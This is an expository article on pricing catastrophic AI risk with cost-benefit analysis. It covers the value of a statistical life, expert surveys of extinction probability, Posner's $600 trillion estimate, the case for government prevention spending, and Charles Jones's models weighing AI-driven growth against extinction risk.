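# Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life applied to catastrophic AI risk

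## How cost-benefit analysis prices a risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a decision by expressing its expected gains and losses in one unit, usually money, and comparing the totals. Governments use it to decide how strict to make rules on air pollution, drug safety or road design. Many of these rules make deaths slightly less likely, so the method needs a monetary value for a lower chance of dying. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have since used the same tools to ask whether the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence justify the chance that it kills a great many people, or everyone, and how much it is worth spending to lower that chance.

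Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Most calculations in this field treat the catastrophe as everyone dying. They combine a price for small risks of death, a formula that extends that price to large risks, and a probability of disaster.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some pollutant, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. On average, one of them will die, though nobody can know which one. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The size of the group doesn't affect the result. If one person would pay w dollars to cut their risk by Δp, then VSL = w/Δp, which here is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

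So the VSL is a rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reaches the same $10 million with an example in which 100,000 people pay $100 each. It cautions that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed a less alarming name, the "value of mortality risk", with prices in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk.

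The $1,000 in the example is a person's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to reduce a risk. Their willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for bearing a risk. In standard theory, the two amounts are very close for a 1-in-10,000 risk, but they can be very far apart for the risks people discuss in connection with AI.

### Where the figures come from

Much of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare the pay of similar workers in jobs with different death rates. If one extra death per 10,000 workers a year goes with an extra $1,000 in annual pay, the implied VSL is again $10 million. Economists make the same inference from purchases of safer cars, bike helmets and smoke detectors. The other main method is to ask people, in structured surveys, what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Both methods can give biased estimates. Workers may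 not know their odds, dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, and people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most people do. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

The estimates therefore vary a lot. EPA's default value is based on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of survey answers, which the agency took from a 1992 book and its own 1997 report to Congress. The lowest estimate in EPA (2017) is $0.85 million and the highest in EPA (2021) is $19.8 million, both in 2006 dollars. The agency fitted a statistical distribution to the 26 estimates and used its mean, $7.4 million, with a standard deviation of $4.7 million. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point to newer and far more extensive evidence, a 2025 review of 277 studies covering 49 countries by the OECD,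 a group of mostly rich countries. They consider the remaining uncertainty well within what public policy can tolerate.

Current official values in the United States are higher than the $10 million common in writing on AI risk. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) value as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The increase is due to inflation and rising incomes. Replacing $10 million with today's agency values raises the dollar value of each expected death by about 40%.

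These agencies apply one average value to everybody, although richer people will pay more for safety. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission made an exception, adopting guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18, to $26 million, in its sensitivity analyses. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing thin evidence (four surveys, some of them by the same researchers) and the oddity of a value that halves when a person turns 18 (Federal Register, 2026). In January 2026, EPA stopped putting any dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone in its air rules, saying its estimates were too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick object that the agency still counts the costs to industry, which are uncertain too, so the comparison now favors weak rules. Their objection applies to any cost-benefit analysis that leaves out a large harm because it is hard to measure, and catastrophic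 AI risk is among the hardest harms to measure.

### Why the rate fails for large risks

EPA's rules typically change a person's chance of dying by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the studies behind the VSL involve risks of roughly that size or smaller. Multiplying the VSL by a much larger risk soon produces sums that few people could pay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) multiplies a 1% risk by a VSL of $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). That is still conceivable, because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and could be spread over many years. The same calculation gives $1 million at a 10% risk and $5 million at 50%, which very few people have.

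Willingness to pay cannot exceed what a person owns, earns and can borrow, so it must grow more slowly than the risk does. Willingness to accept has no such limit, and many people would refuse to play a round of Russian roulette for any amount of money. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by a large risk therefore overstates what people can pay to avoid the risk and understates what they would demand to accept it.

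### Adding up across people and years

Once an analyst has everyone's gains and losses in dollars, the usual rule is to add them up and approve the policy if the total is positive. This is the potential compensation test, also called the Kaldor–Hicks test after two economists of the 1930s. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A project that gives its investors $12 million and costs its neighbours $10 million passes even if the investors pay the neighbours nothing. EPA acknowledges that the test ignores who gains and who loses, and says policymakers will typically need other information as well.

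Gains and losses also fall in different years. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At a rate r, a benefit of X that arrives in t years counts as X/(1+r)^t today. US agencies have long used 3% and 7%. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3% rate represents society's preference for having things sooner, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. The choice of rate makes little difference over a few years but a large one over a century. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $52,000 today at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.

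In Kearsley's figures, an American aged 40 can expect another 40.7 years of life. At a 3% discount rate, those years are worth as much as 23.1 years enjoyed right away, and at 7%, 13.7. HHS divides its $14.1 million value of a statistical life by these discounted totals to price a single year of life, and gets $611,000 at 3% and $1.03 million at 7%. The higher rate gives the higher price because the same $14.1 million is spread over fewer effective years. HHS does a similar calculation for the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is. The same 40-year-old can expect 33.6 QALYs before discounting, and at a 3% rate HHS values each at $726,000.

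### From dollars to utility

For large risks, economists replace the fixed rate with a utility function, a formula for how well off a person is at each level of consumption. The one in most of the AI papers is a standard tool of macroeconomics, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's annual consumption, and γ is the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to utility, so doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2. When γ = 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which economists call logarithmic utility.

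Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is greater than 1, the second term is negative, so without the positive constant ū, the formula would rank every life below death.

The same constant also puts a ceiling on how good life can get. With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, which approaches ū as consumption c grows but never reaches it. The same holds for any γ above 1. Logarithmic utility rises slowly but has no ceiling. Whether one believes in the ceiling matters a great deal for AI, because the promised benefit is mostly very high consumption and the feared loss is total.

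What, then, is a year of life worth? Losing a year costs a person u(c) in utility. One dollar is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, so the year is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. Dividing once more by c expresses this in years of the person's own consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

For the function above, v(c) equals ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c in the logarithmic case. In both cases, v(c) rises as people get richer, and faster when γ is higher.

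Jones calculates v(c) from the VSL. A value of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live comes to $250,000 a year. In his 2023 paper, consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000. The ratio is 6.25, which he rounds to 6, so a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Like the VSL, this is a rate for small risks, so it doesn't imply that anyone could spend six times what they consume. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is worth about 6% of a year's consumption. The ratio is well above 1 because someone who dies loses all their consumption, including the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter and do far more for a person than the last few thousand.

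The ratio of 6 is only a rough figure. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000, which gives a ratio of about 4.5 with the same $250,000. Spreading the HHS value of $14.1 million over 40.7 years without discounting, then dividing by the same $56,000, gives about 6. Using the HHS value for a year of life at a 3% discount rate instead gives nearly 11. Jones's number is well within this range, but a result that depends on v being 6 rather than 5 or 10 is suspect.

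Jones sets today's consumption to 1. Since v = 6 at that level, the constant ū is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth could raise a person's yearly utility only from 6 to 7, while death would reduce it to 0.

We can use these numbers to calculate how badly the VSL misleads for large risks. Suppose γ = 2 and a person faces a single chance p of dying now, but otherwise lives on at today's consumption. All payments are a constant share of consumption for the rest of their life. The VSL rule values the risk at 6p. The most they would pay to remove it is the share w that solves u(1−w) = (1−p)u(1), which is 6p/(1+6p). The least they would accept for bearing it is the raise a that solves (1−p)u(1+a) = u(1), which is 6p/(1−7p).

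| Chance of death | VSL rule | Willingness to pay | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | no amount |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | no amount |

Up to a risk of about 1%, the three columns nearly agree, and multiplying by the VSL introduces little error. At 10%, the person would give up 38% of their consumption to escape the risk but would want their consumption tripled to accept it. At one in seven or higher, no increase in consumption is enough, because a six-in-seven chance of the highest possible utility, 7, is worth exactly the 6 they already have. With logarithmic utility, a large enough increase always suffices, but consumption would have to rise about 4.5-fold for a 20% risk and about 400-fold for a 50% risk.

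### The probability of an AI catastrophe

The last input, the chance of disaster, is the least certain. Jones (2023) tries risks of 1% and 2% a year and describes both values as "completely made up". Others take their figures from surveys of experts.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives some of the newest estimates. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and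 10%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause catastrophic harm within five years, where "catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of such harm to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Even with practical safeguards in place, they gave all 24 more than 5%. At a VSL of $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, so the definition covers events of very different sizes. Both thresholds are minimums far below extinction, so these percentages provide little information about the chance that everyone dies.

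The older survey that Jones cites covered an outcome closer to the one the models assume. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports this 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Modellers have to choose between the two figures, and one who treats every respondent as equally credible should use the mean, which roughly triples the risk compared with using the median.

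Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This is an argument about priorities, and it doesn't challenge the 5% estimate. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four different wordings, and that three gave a median of 5% and one a median of 10%. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single phrase, but this is little evidence of how well AI researchers can forecast an event with no precedent.

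Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a version of the same question of people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer before the event began was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference mostly to who chose to attend, to changes in the question and its answer format, and to two more years of AI progress. Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from effectively zero to 99.9%, and notes that many lack a time frame and that people mean different things by "doom".

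Because the definitions differ, a modeller who enters the panel's 10%, or the 5% from Grace and colleagues, as the chance that everyone dies overstates the deaths those experts were predicting, possibly by a lot. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity causes a tenth as many deaths as extinction, and nobody dies in some versions of permanent disempowerment.

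## Early prices for human extinction and the case for government spending

A cost-benefit analysis of extinction risk needs a monetary value for the loss as well as a probability. Richard Posner, a law professor who was then a US appeals judge, put the loss at $600 trillion in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The figure still appears in work on AI, though Posner set AI aside because he thought superintelligent machines were decades of scientific advance away from being a real threat. He wrote instead about asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, points out that Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue for stronger precautions, although its critics often regarded it as an excuse for not regulating.

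### How $50,000 a life becomes $600 trillion

Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, sets out the calculation. Posner took the 6 billion people then alive, doubled the number to account for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000:

6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

The arithmetic is right, but the value per life is very low. The EPA's figure at the time was $6.1 million, about 120 times as much. Posner accepted values of a few million dollars for ordinary risks and cut them a hundredfold only where the chance of death was below one in a million. At $5 million per life, removing a one-in-ten-million risk is already worth only 50 cents to each person, and Posner's cut reduces that to half a cent.

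Posner gave three reasons, and Parson finds none of them persuasive. The first was that studies of wages and purchases don't cover such tiny risks. They don't, but that isn't evidence that people value avoiding them less, and the payments would be too small to observe anyway. Posner also argued that people ignore tiny risks. They often do, but they tend to overestimate risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, as extinction is. Finally, he argued by analogy that because willingness to pay stops being proportional to risk when risks are large, it may also do so when they are tiny. But proportionality fails for large risks because people can't afford to pay more, and almost anyone can afford 50 cents.

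The cut also produces odd totals. Posner considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people and has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking each year. Since this probability is above his one-in-a-million threshold, he valued each life at $2 million and put the loss at $3 quadrillion. Killing a quarter of humanity therefore costs five times as much as killing everyone. A bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans, at $7 million each, also costs more than extinction.

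In Posner's defence, he used the low value only as a lower bound, for the two least likely disasters in the book. He concluded in both cases that more protection was justified, and a higher value would strengthen that conclusion.

### The particle accelerator

One of those two disasters was a possible accident at a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists had asked whether its collisions could create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert the matter around it into more of the same until the Earth became a dense ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely.

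Posner supposed that the collider would bring benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. Discounting these benefits at 3% and subtracting costs of $1.7 billion leaves a net gain of about $400 million. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. With a loss of $600 trillion if disaster occurs, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade after discounting. Including this loss lowers the collider's net value to about minus $100 million, or nearer minus $80 million with less rounding, so it fails the cost-benefit test.

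Small changes to the inputs reverse this result. The Harvard Crimson reports Posner's 1 in 10 million as the chance over the whole decade rather than each year. On that reading, the expected loss is only about $50 million, and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. Physicists' upper bounds on the risk ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, which puts the expected loss between $100 billion and $10,000. Valuing each life at $5 million instead of $50,000 also raises Posner's expected loss to $50 billion, more than any plausible benefit from the research. Parson concludes that the exercise is useful for making people ask what the research is for and what it risks, but that people must still make the decision themselves.

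An article from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the whole idea of such a price. It called the $600 trillion figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of Posner's method, arguing that nobody can quantify such things. But governments already trade off money against such losses when they decide whether to spend on preventing disasters. Posner tried to make this trade-off explicit with what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides current spending on a risk by the loss it threatens to find the probability that would justify the spending. The world was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Dividing that by $3 quadrillion, the loss from the smaller strike, gives a probability of about 1 in 750 million a year. The real probability was some 3,000 times higher.

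A gap that wide suggests, but doesn't prove, that spending was too low. Whether more spending is justified depends on how much risk the next dollar removes. Even when the potential loss is terrible, the right amount to spend on a risk is zero if no available measure can reduce it.

### The same price in a report on AI

In a report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected 12 concrete scenarios in which people lose control of AI and ranked them using economic damage as a stand-in for severity. For the four that end in extinction, they used $543.5 trillion, the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. They also used his $50,000 per life to estimate the cost of an engineered pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity at $100 trillion to $140 trillion.

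The report describes $50,000 as the value of a statistical life, without Posner's condition that it applies only to risks below one in a million. Hardly anyone who worries about AI puts the risk that low, and the expert medians in the previous section are hundreds or thousands of times higher. Under Posner's rule, the ordinary value, in the millions, should therefore be used for AI catastrophe. The report also uses his 2004 population figure of 6 billion.

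Multiplying today's 8 billion people by a VSL of $10 million gives $80 quadrillion, about 150 times the report's figure.

| Method | Calculation | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | Market value of everything people own | $487 trillion |
| Posner | 6 billion × 2 × $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| VSL adjusted for income | 8 billion × $1.6 million | $13 quadrillion |
| US VSL for everyone | 8 billion × $10 million | $80 quadrillion |

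These methods measure different things. World wealth is what people's houses, shares and land would sell for, less their debts. It leaves out most of their future earnings and all the value they place on being alive, so by this measure the death of someone who owns nothing is no loss. World wealth comes to about $61,000 per person. This is close to Posner's $50,000 only by coincidence, so the match doesn't support either figure.

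The $80 quadrillion is the VSL summed over everyone in the world. It is over 160 times the world's wealth, so it makes sense only when multiplied by a small change in probability. It also applies the American VSL to people who are mostly much poorer. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, the world average is about $1.6 million and the total is about $13 quadrillion, which is still 24 times the report's figure.

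The choice hardly matters for the report's own purpose. Stix and colleagues plot their scenarios on a logarithmic scale on which extinction scores about 100, and using $80 quadrillion would move it to about 115. They also acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect proxy, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. But the choice would matter a great deal in a spending decision. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. The benefit is $80 billion if extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, but only about $540 million if it is valued at $543.5 trillion, so the benefit far exceeds the programme's cost at the higher value and falls far short of it at the lower one.

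### A programme of prevention and its cost per life

A government can decide on a precaution without setting a price for extinction. It can count only its own citizens and value their lives as it does in any other safety rule. Shulman and Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as causes.

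Their risk estimates come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. His 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then ends in catastrophe. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

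1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over time, the risk is 1.85% per decade. At least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people would die, so each American's risk of dying this way is at least five-ninths of that, or about 1% after allowing for those who die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley compare this with the risk of dying in a car accident, which is about a tenth as high.

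They then propose a decade of spending on better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at under $400 billion and assume that the spending would lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

This reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, at about $2.2 million each. The Department of Transportation's VSL was $11.8 million when these figures were taken, so it would routinely pay several times as much to prevent a road death.

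The programme passes a cost-benefit test even on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. At the department's lowest value of $7 million per life, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays all the costs immediately and the benefits arrive only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, alone exceeds the cost. The programme therefore passes even on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

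These figures also leave out everyone outside the United States. A 0.1-point reduction saves at least 5 million lives worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 each, and fewer than 4% of those lives are American. Countries that shared the cost could therefore justify much more expensive measures than any of them could alone.

### Doubts about the risk and the effect

Ord's estimates are one person's judgments, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge several weaknesses in the evidence. No catastrophe on this scale has happened, so there is no past frequency to extrapolate from. Scientists disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a famine that kills billions. Machine learning researchers have given very different answers to slightly reworded questions about when advanced AI will arrive. Most of the danger may come in later decades, in which case 1.85% is too high for this decade. Shulman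 and Thornley reply that the world may also be better prepared by then, and that their conclusion often requires only that the risks exceed some low value.

That reply is mostly right, because the calculation of benefits uses the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, not the 1.85% total risk. The total risk matters only as a limit on how large a reduction is believable. A reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, but half of a 0.2% risk, which is much harder to believe. The preferred reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of all the risk Ord's figures imply.

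The support for the 0.1 points is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that in at least one in 1,000 of them the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. Several of the nuclear measures are treaties, which money alone can't buy, and they concede that experts disagree about the effects. On their most cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so there isn't much room for error. The margin also shrinks if officials value health instead of statistical lives. At $100,000 per QALY the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, it is half that and the programme fails. (Posner's value for a whole life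 is the same as this threshold for a single healthy year.)

The case for government spending is much stronger for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and outbreaks that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Those measures make up over 90% of the itemised budget, so most of the spending can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event.

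This defence doesn't help with AI, which accounts for more than half of the risk but at most $10 billion of the spending. But because that budget is small, it needs to achieve little to be worthwhile. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Safety research may not achieve even that, but rejecting the spending on those grounds requires very strong doubt. The case for the AI spending is therefore stronger than the case for the whole programme.

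### Why longtermists might settle for ordinary accounting

Longtermists are people particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well, and many of them think the main reason to prevent extinction is the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley advise them not to base government policy on this reason. It would justify extreme sacrifices today, such as large cuts to pensions and medical care, for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject a government that imposed such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley cite Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) as one example of what to avoid. In their account, it supports calculating cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then applying the thresholds of standard cost-benefit analysis to argue for public funding. If governments funded everything that passed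 such a test, they would spend more than most citizens could accept.

They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The measures that save the most lives now are often the ones that most reduce the risk of extinction, and returns diminish steeply after that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in extinction, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an escape ends in extinction, the same laboratories reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

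The main exception is spending that does little for people alive today, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. For this spending, Shulman and Thornley think governments should count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but shouldn't press governments to spend more than the public is willing to fund.

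Longtermism needn't lead to extreme demands, because someone can care a great deal about future generations and still limit what the present one must give up. A finance ministry can use cost-benefit analysis to work out how much risk a billion dollars has to remove, but a view with such limits doesn't provide that figure. The cost-benefit argument has reached at least one government. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, concludes that standard methods support large spending on prevention even if the unborn are given no weight, and cites Jones's model of spending on AI safety among its evidence.

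Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are research and governance work, and their calculation includes only what the government would spend on it. A policy that delayed or halted AI would also deprive people of income and medical advances, a loss they don't estimate.

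## Jones's model of faster growth against extinction risk

Charles Jones estimates what people would lose without AI and weighs it against the chance of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), a 2023 working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls the problem "the Oppenheimer question". If AI will raise economic growth to 10% a year provided nothing goes wrong, but there is a small chance that it kills everyone, how large a chance would you accept?

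Jones thinks an AI able to transform living standards is probably also the kind most likely to pose an existential risk. In the first of his two models, society chooses how long to run the AI. In the second, society decides once and for all whether to use it.

### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Growth and risk both stop when society switches the AI off. Society chooses the number of years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and accumulated risk from those T years occur at the start. If society survives, everyone consumes c = c₀e^(gT) each year forever, where c₀ is consumption today.

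The chance of surviving is e^(−δT). With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

W(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N and ρ multiply everything, so they have no effect on the best choice of T. One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c), a cost of δu(c). It also raises consumption by gc, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), for a gain of gcu′(c). Society should continue until the cost catches up with the gain, so that δu(c) = gcu′(c). Dividing both sides by δcu′(c) gives

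v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

So society should run the AI until v(c), the value of a year of life, reaches g/δ years of consumption. The rule works because v(c) rises as people get richer. They have more to lose, while another 10% of consumption adds no more to their well-being than before, and adds less if γ is above 1.

Jones sets g at a deliberately generous 10%, five times the average American growth rate of the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, then g/δ = 10, and AI should run until v rises from 6 today to 10. With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + log c when today's consumption is 1, so log c must reach 4. Consumption therefore rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

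With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so consumption rises by only 57% before AI should stop.

| γ | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, American income per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870 and is now roughly 55 times that of the world's poorest countries.

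If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so for all three values of γ, society should never switch the AI on. With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk cuts the best period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

In the model, starting to use AI is worthwhile only if g/δ exceeds today's v. At 10% growth, the yearly risk has to be below 1.67%. At a 1% yearly risk, growth has to be above 6%, and Jones isn't sure AI will achieve that. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all automated work, yet American growth stayed near 2%. Tasks that are essential but hard to improve may limit AI's effect on growth in the same way, and on a pessimistic view AI will only keep growth from slowing.

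The rule is just as sensitive to v, which could plausibly range from about 4.5 to nearly 11. With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, a starting v of 4.5 would justify using AI for 55 years, with a 42% cumulative chance of extinction. A starting v of 10 or more would rule AI out. The well-known one-in-three gamble therefore depends on the choice of v, even for someone who accepts logarithmic utility.

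The gamble raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.7 (a 67% chance of 10), the same gain as a safe doubling of consumption. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would double consumption in about 35 years without any AI, but this model assumes that consumption stays flat unless AI runs. With γ = 2, the best gamble is worth about as much as a safe 9% increase in consumption.

Making AI safer can increase the total extinction risk that society should take. With logarithmic utility, cutting the annual risk δ from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the optimal time to run AI from 40 years to 140 and raises the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%. With γ = 2, the same cut raises the total chance only from 4.4% to 5.3%, and no combination of g and δ gives a total above 5.4%. Utility has a ceiling when γ = 2, so further growth isn't worth even a small risk once people are a few times richer than today.

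This makes it important whose γ counts. In an article from Stanford's business school, which the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) republished as *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate far more risk than the average person, and so may take gambles that the public would refuse. (Poorer people may accept more risk too, because they gain more from extra consumption.)

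### A single decision to use AI or not

The second model unfolds over time instead of all at once. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI, and people are born and die. If society adopts AI, it faces a single, immediate risk of extinction and, if it survives, grows faster permanently. The risk cutoff is the highest such risk at which adopting AI still gives more expected welfare than doing without it.

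Write U₀ for total welfare without AI and U₁ for total welfare with AI, if everyone survives. With a one-time risk p, adopting AI is better as long as (1 − p)U₁ > U₀, so the cutoff is

p* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Jones discounts future welfare at an effective rate r = ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the yearly chance that a person dies. Births lower the rate because they add people to the future, and deaths raise it because they remove people. He sets m at 1%, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and ρ − b at 1%, so r is 2%.

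When γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, so it falls short of its ceiling of 7 by 1/c. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall shrinks as consumption grows, so its discounted total is 1/(r + g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. With ordinary growth of 2%, this total is 1/0.04 = 25, so U₀ is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, it is 1/0.12 = 8.3, so U₁ is 341.7. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

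Now suppose AI produces a singularity, which in this model means infinite consumption from the first day. The shortfall disappears and U₁ is 350. The cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1%. Jones's formula for this case is

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2, v = 6 and both g₀ and r at 2%, this is 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is how far today's utility of 6 falls short of the ceiling of 7, as a share of the ceiling. The 1/2 appears because ordinary growth would remove half of the total shortfall anyway. Only the other half is a reason to gamble on AI.

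| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

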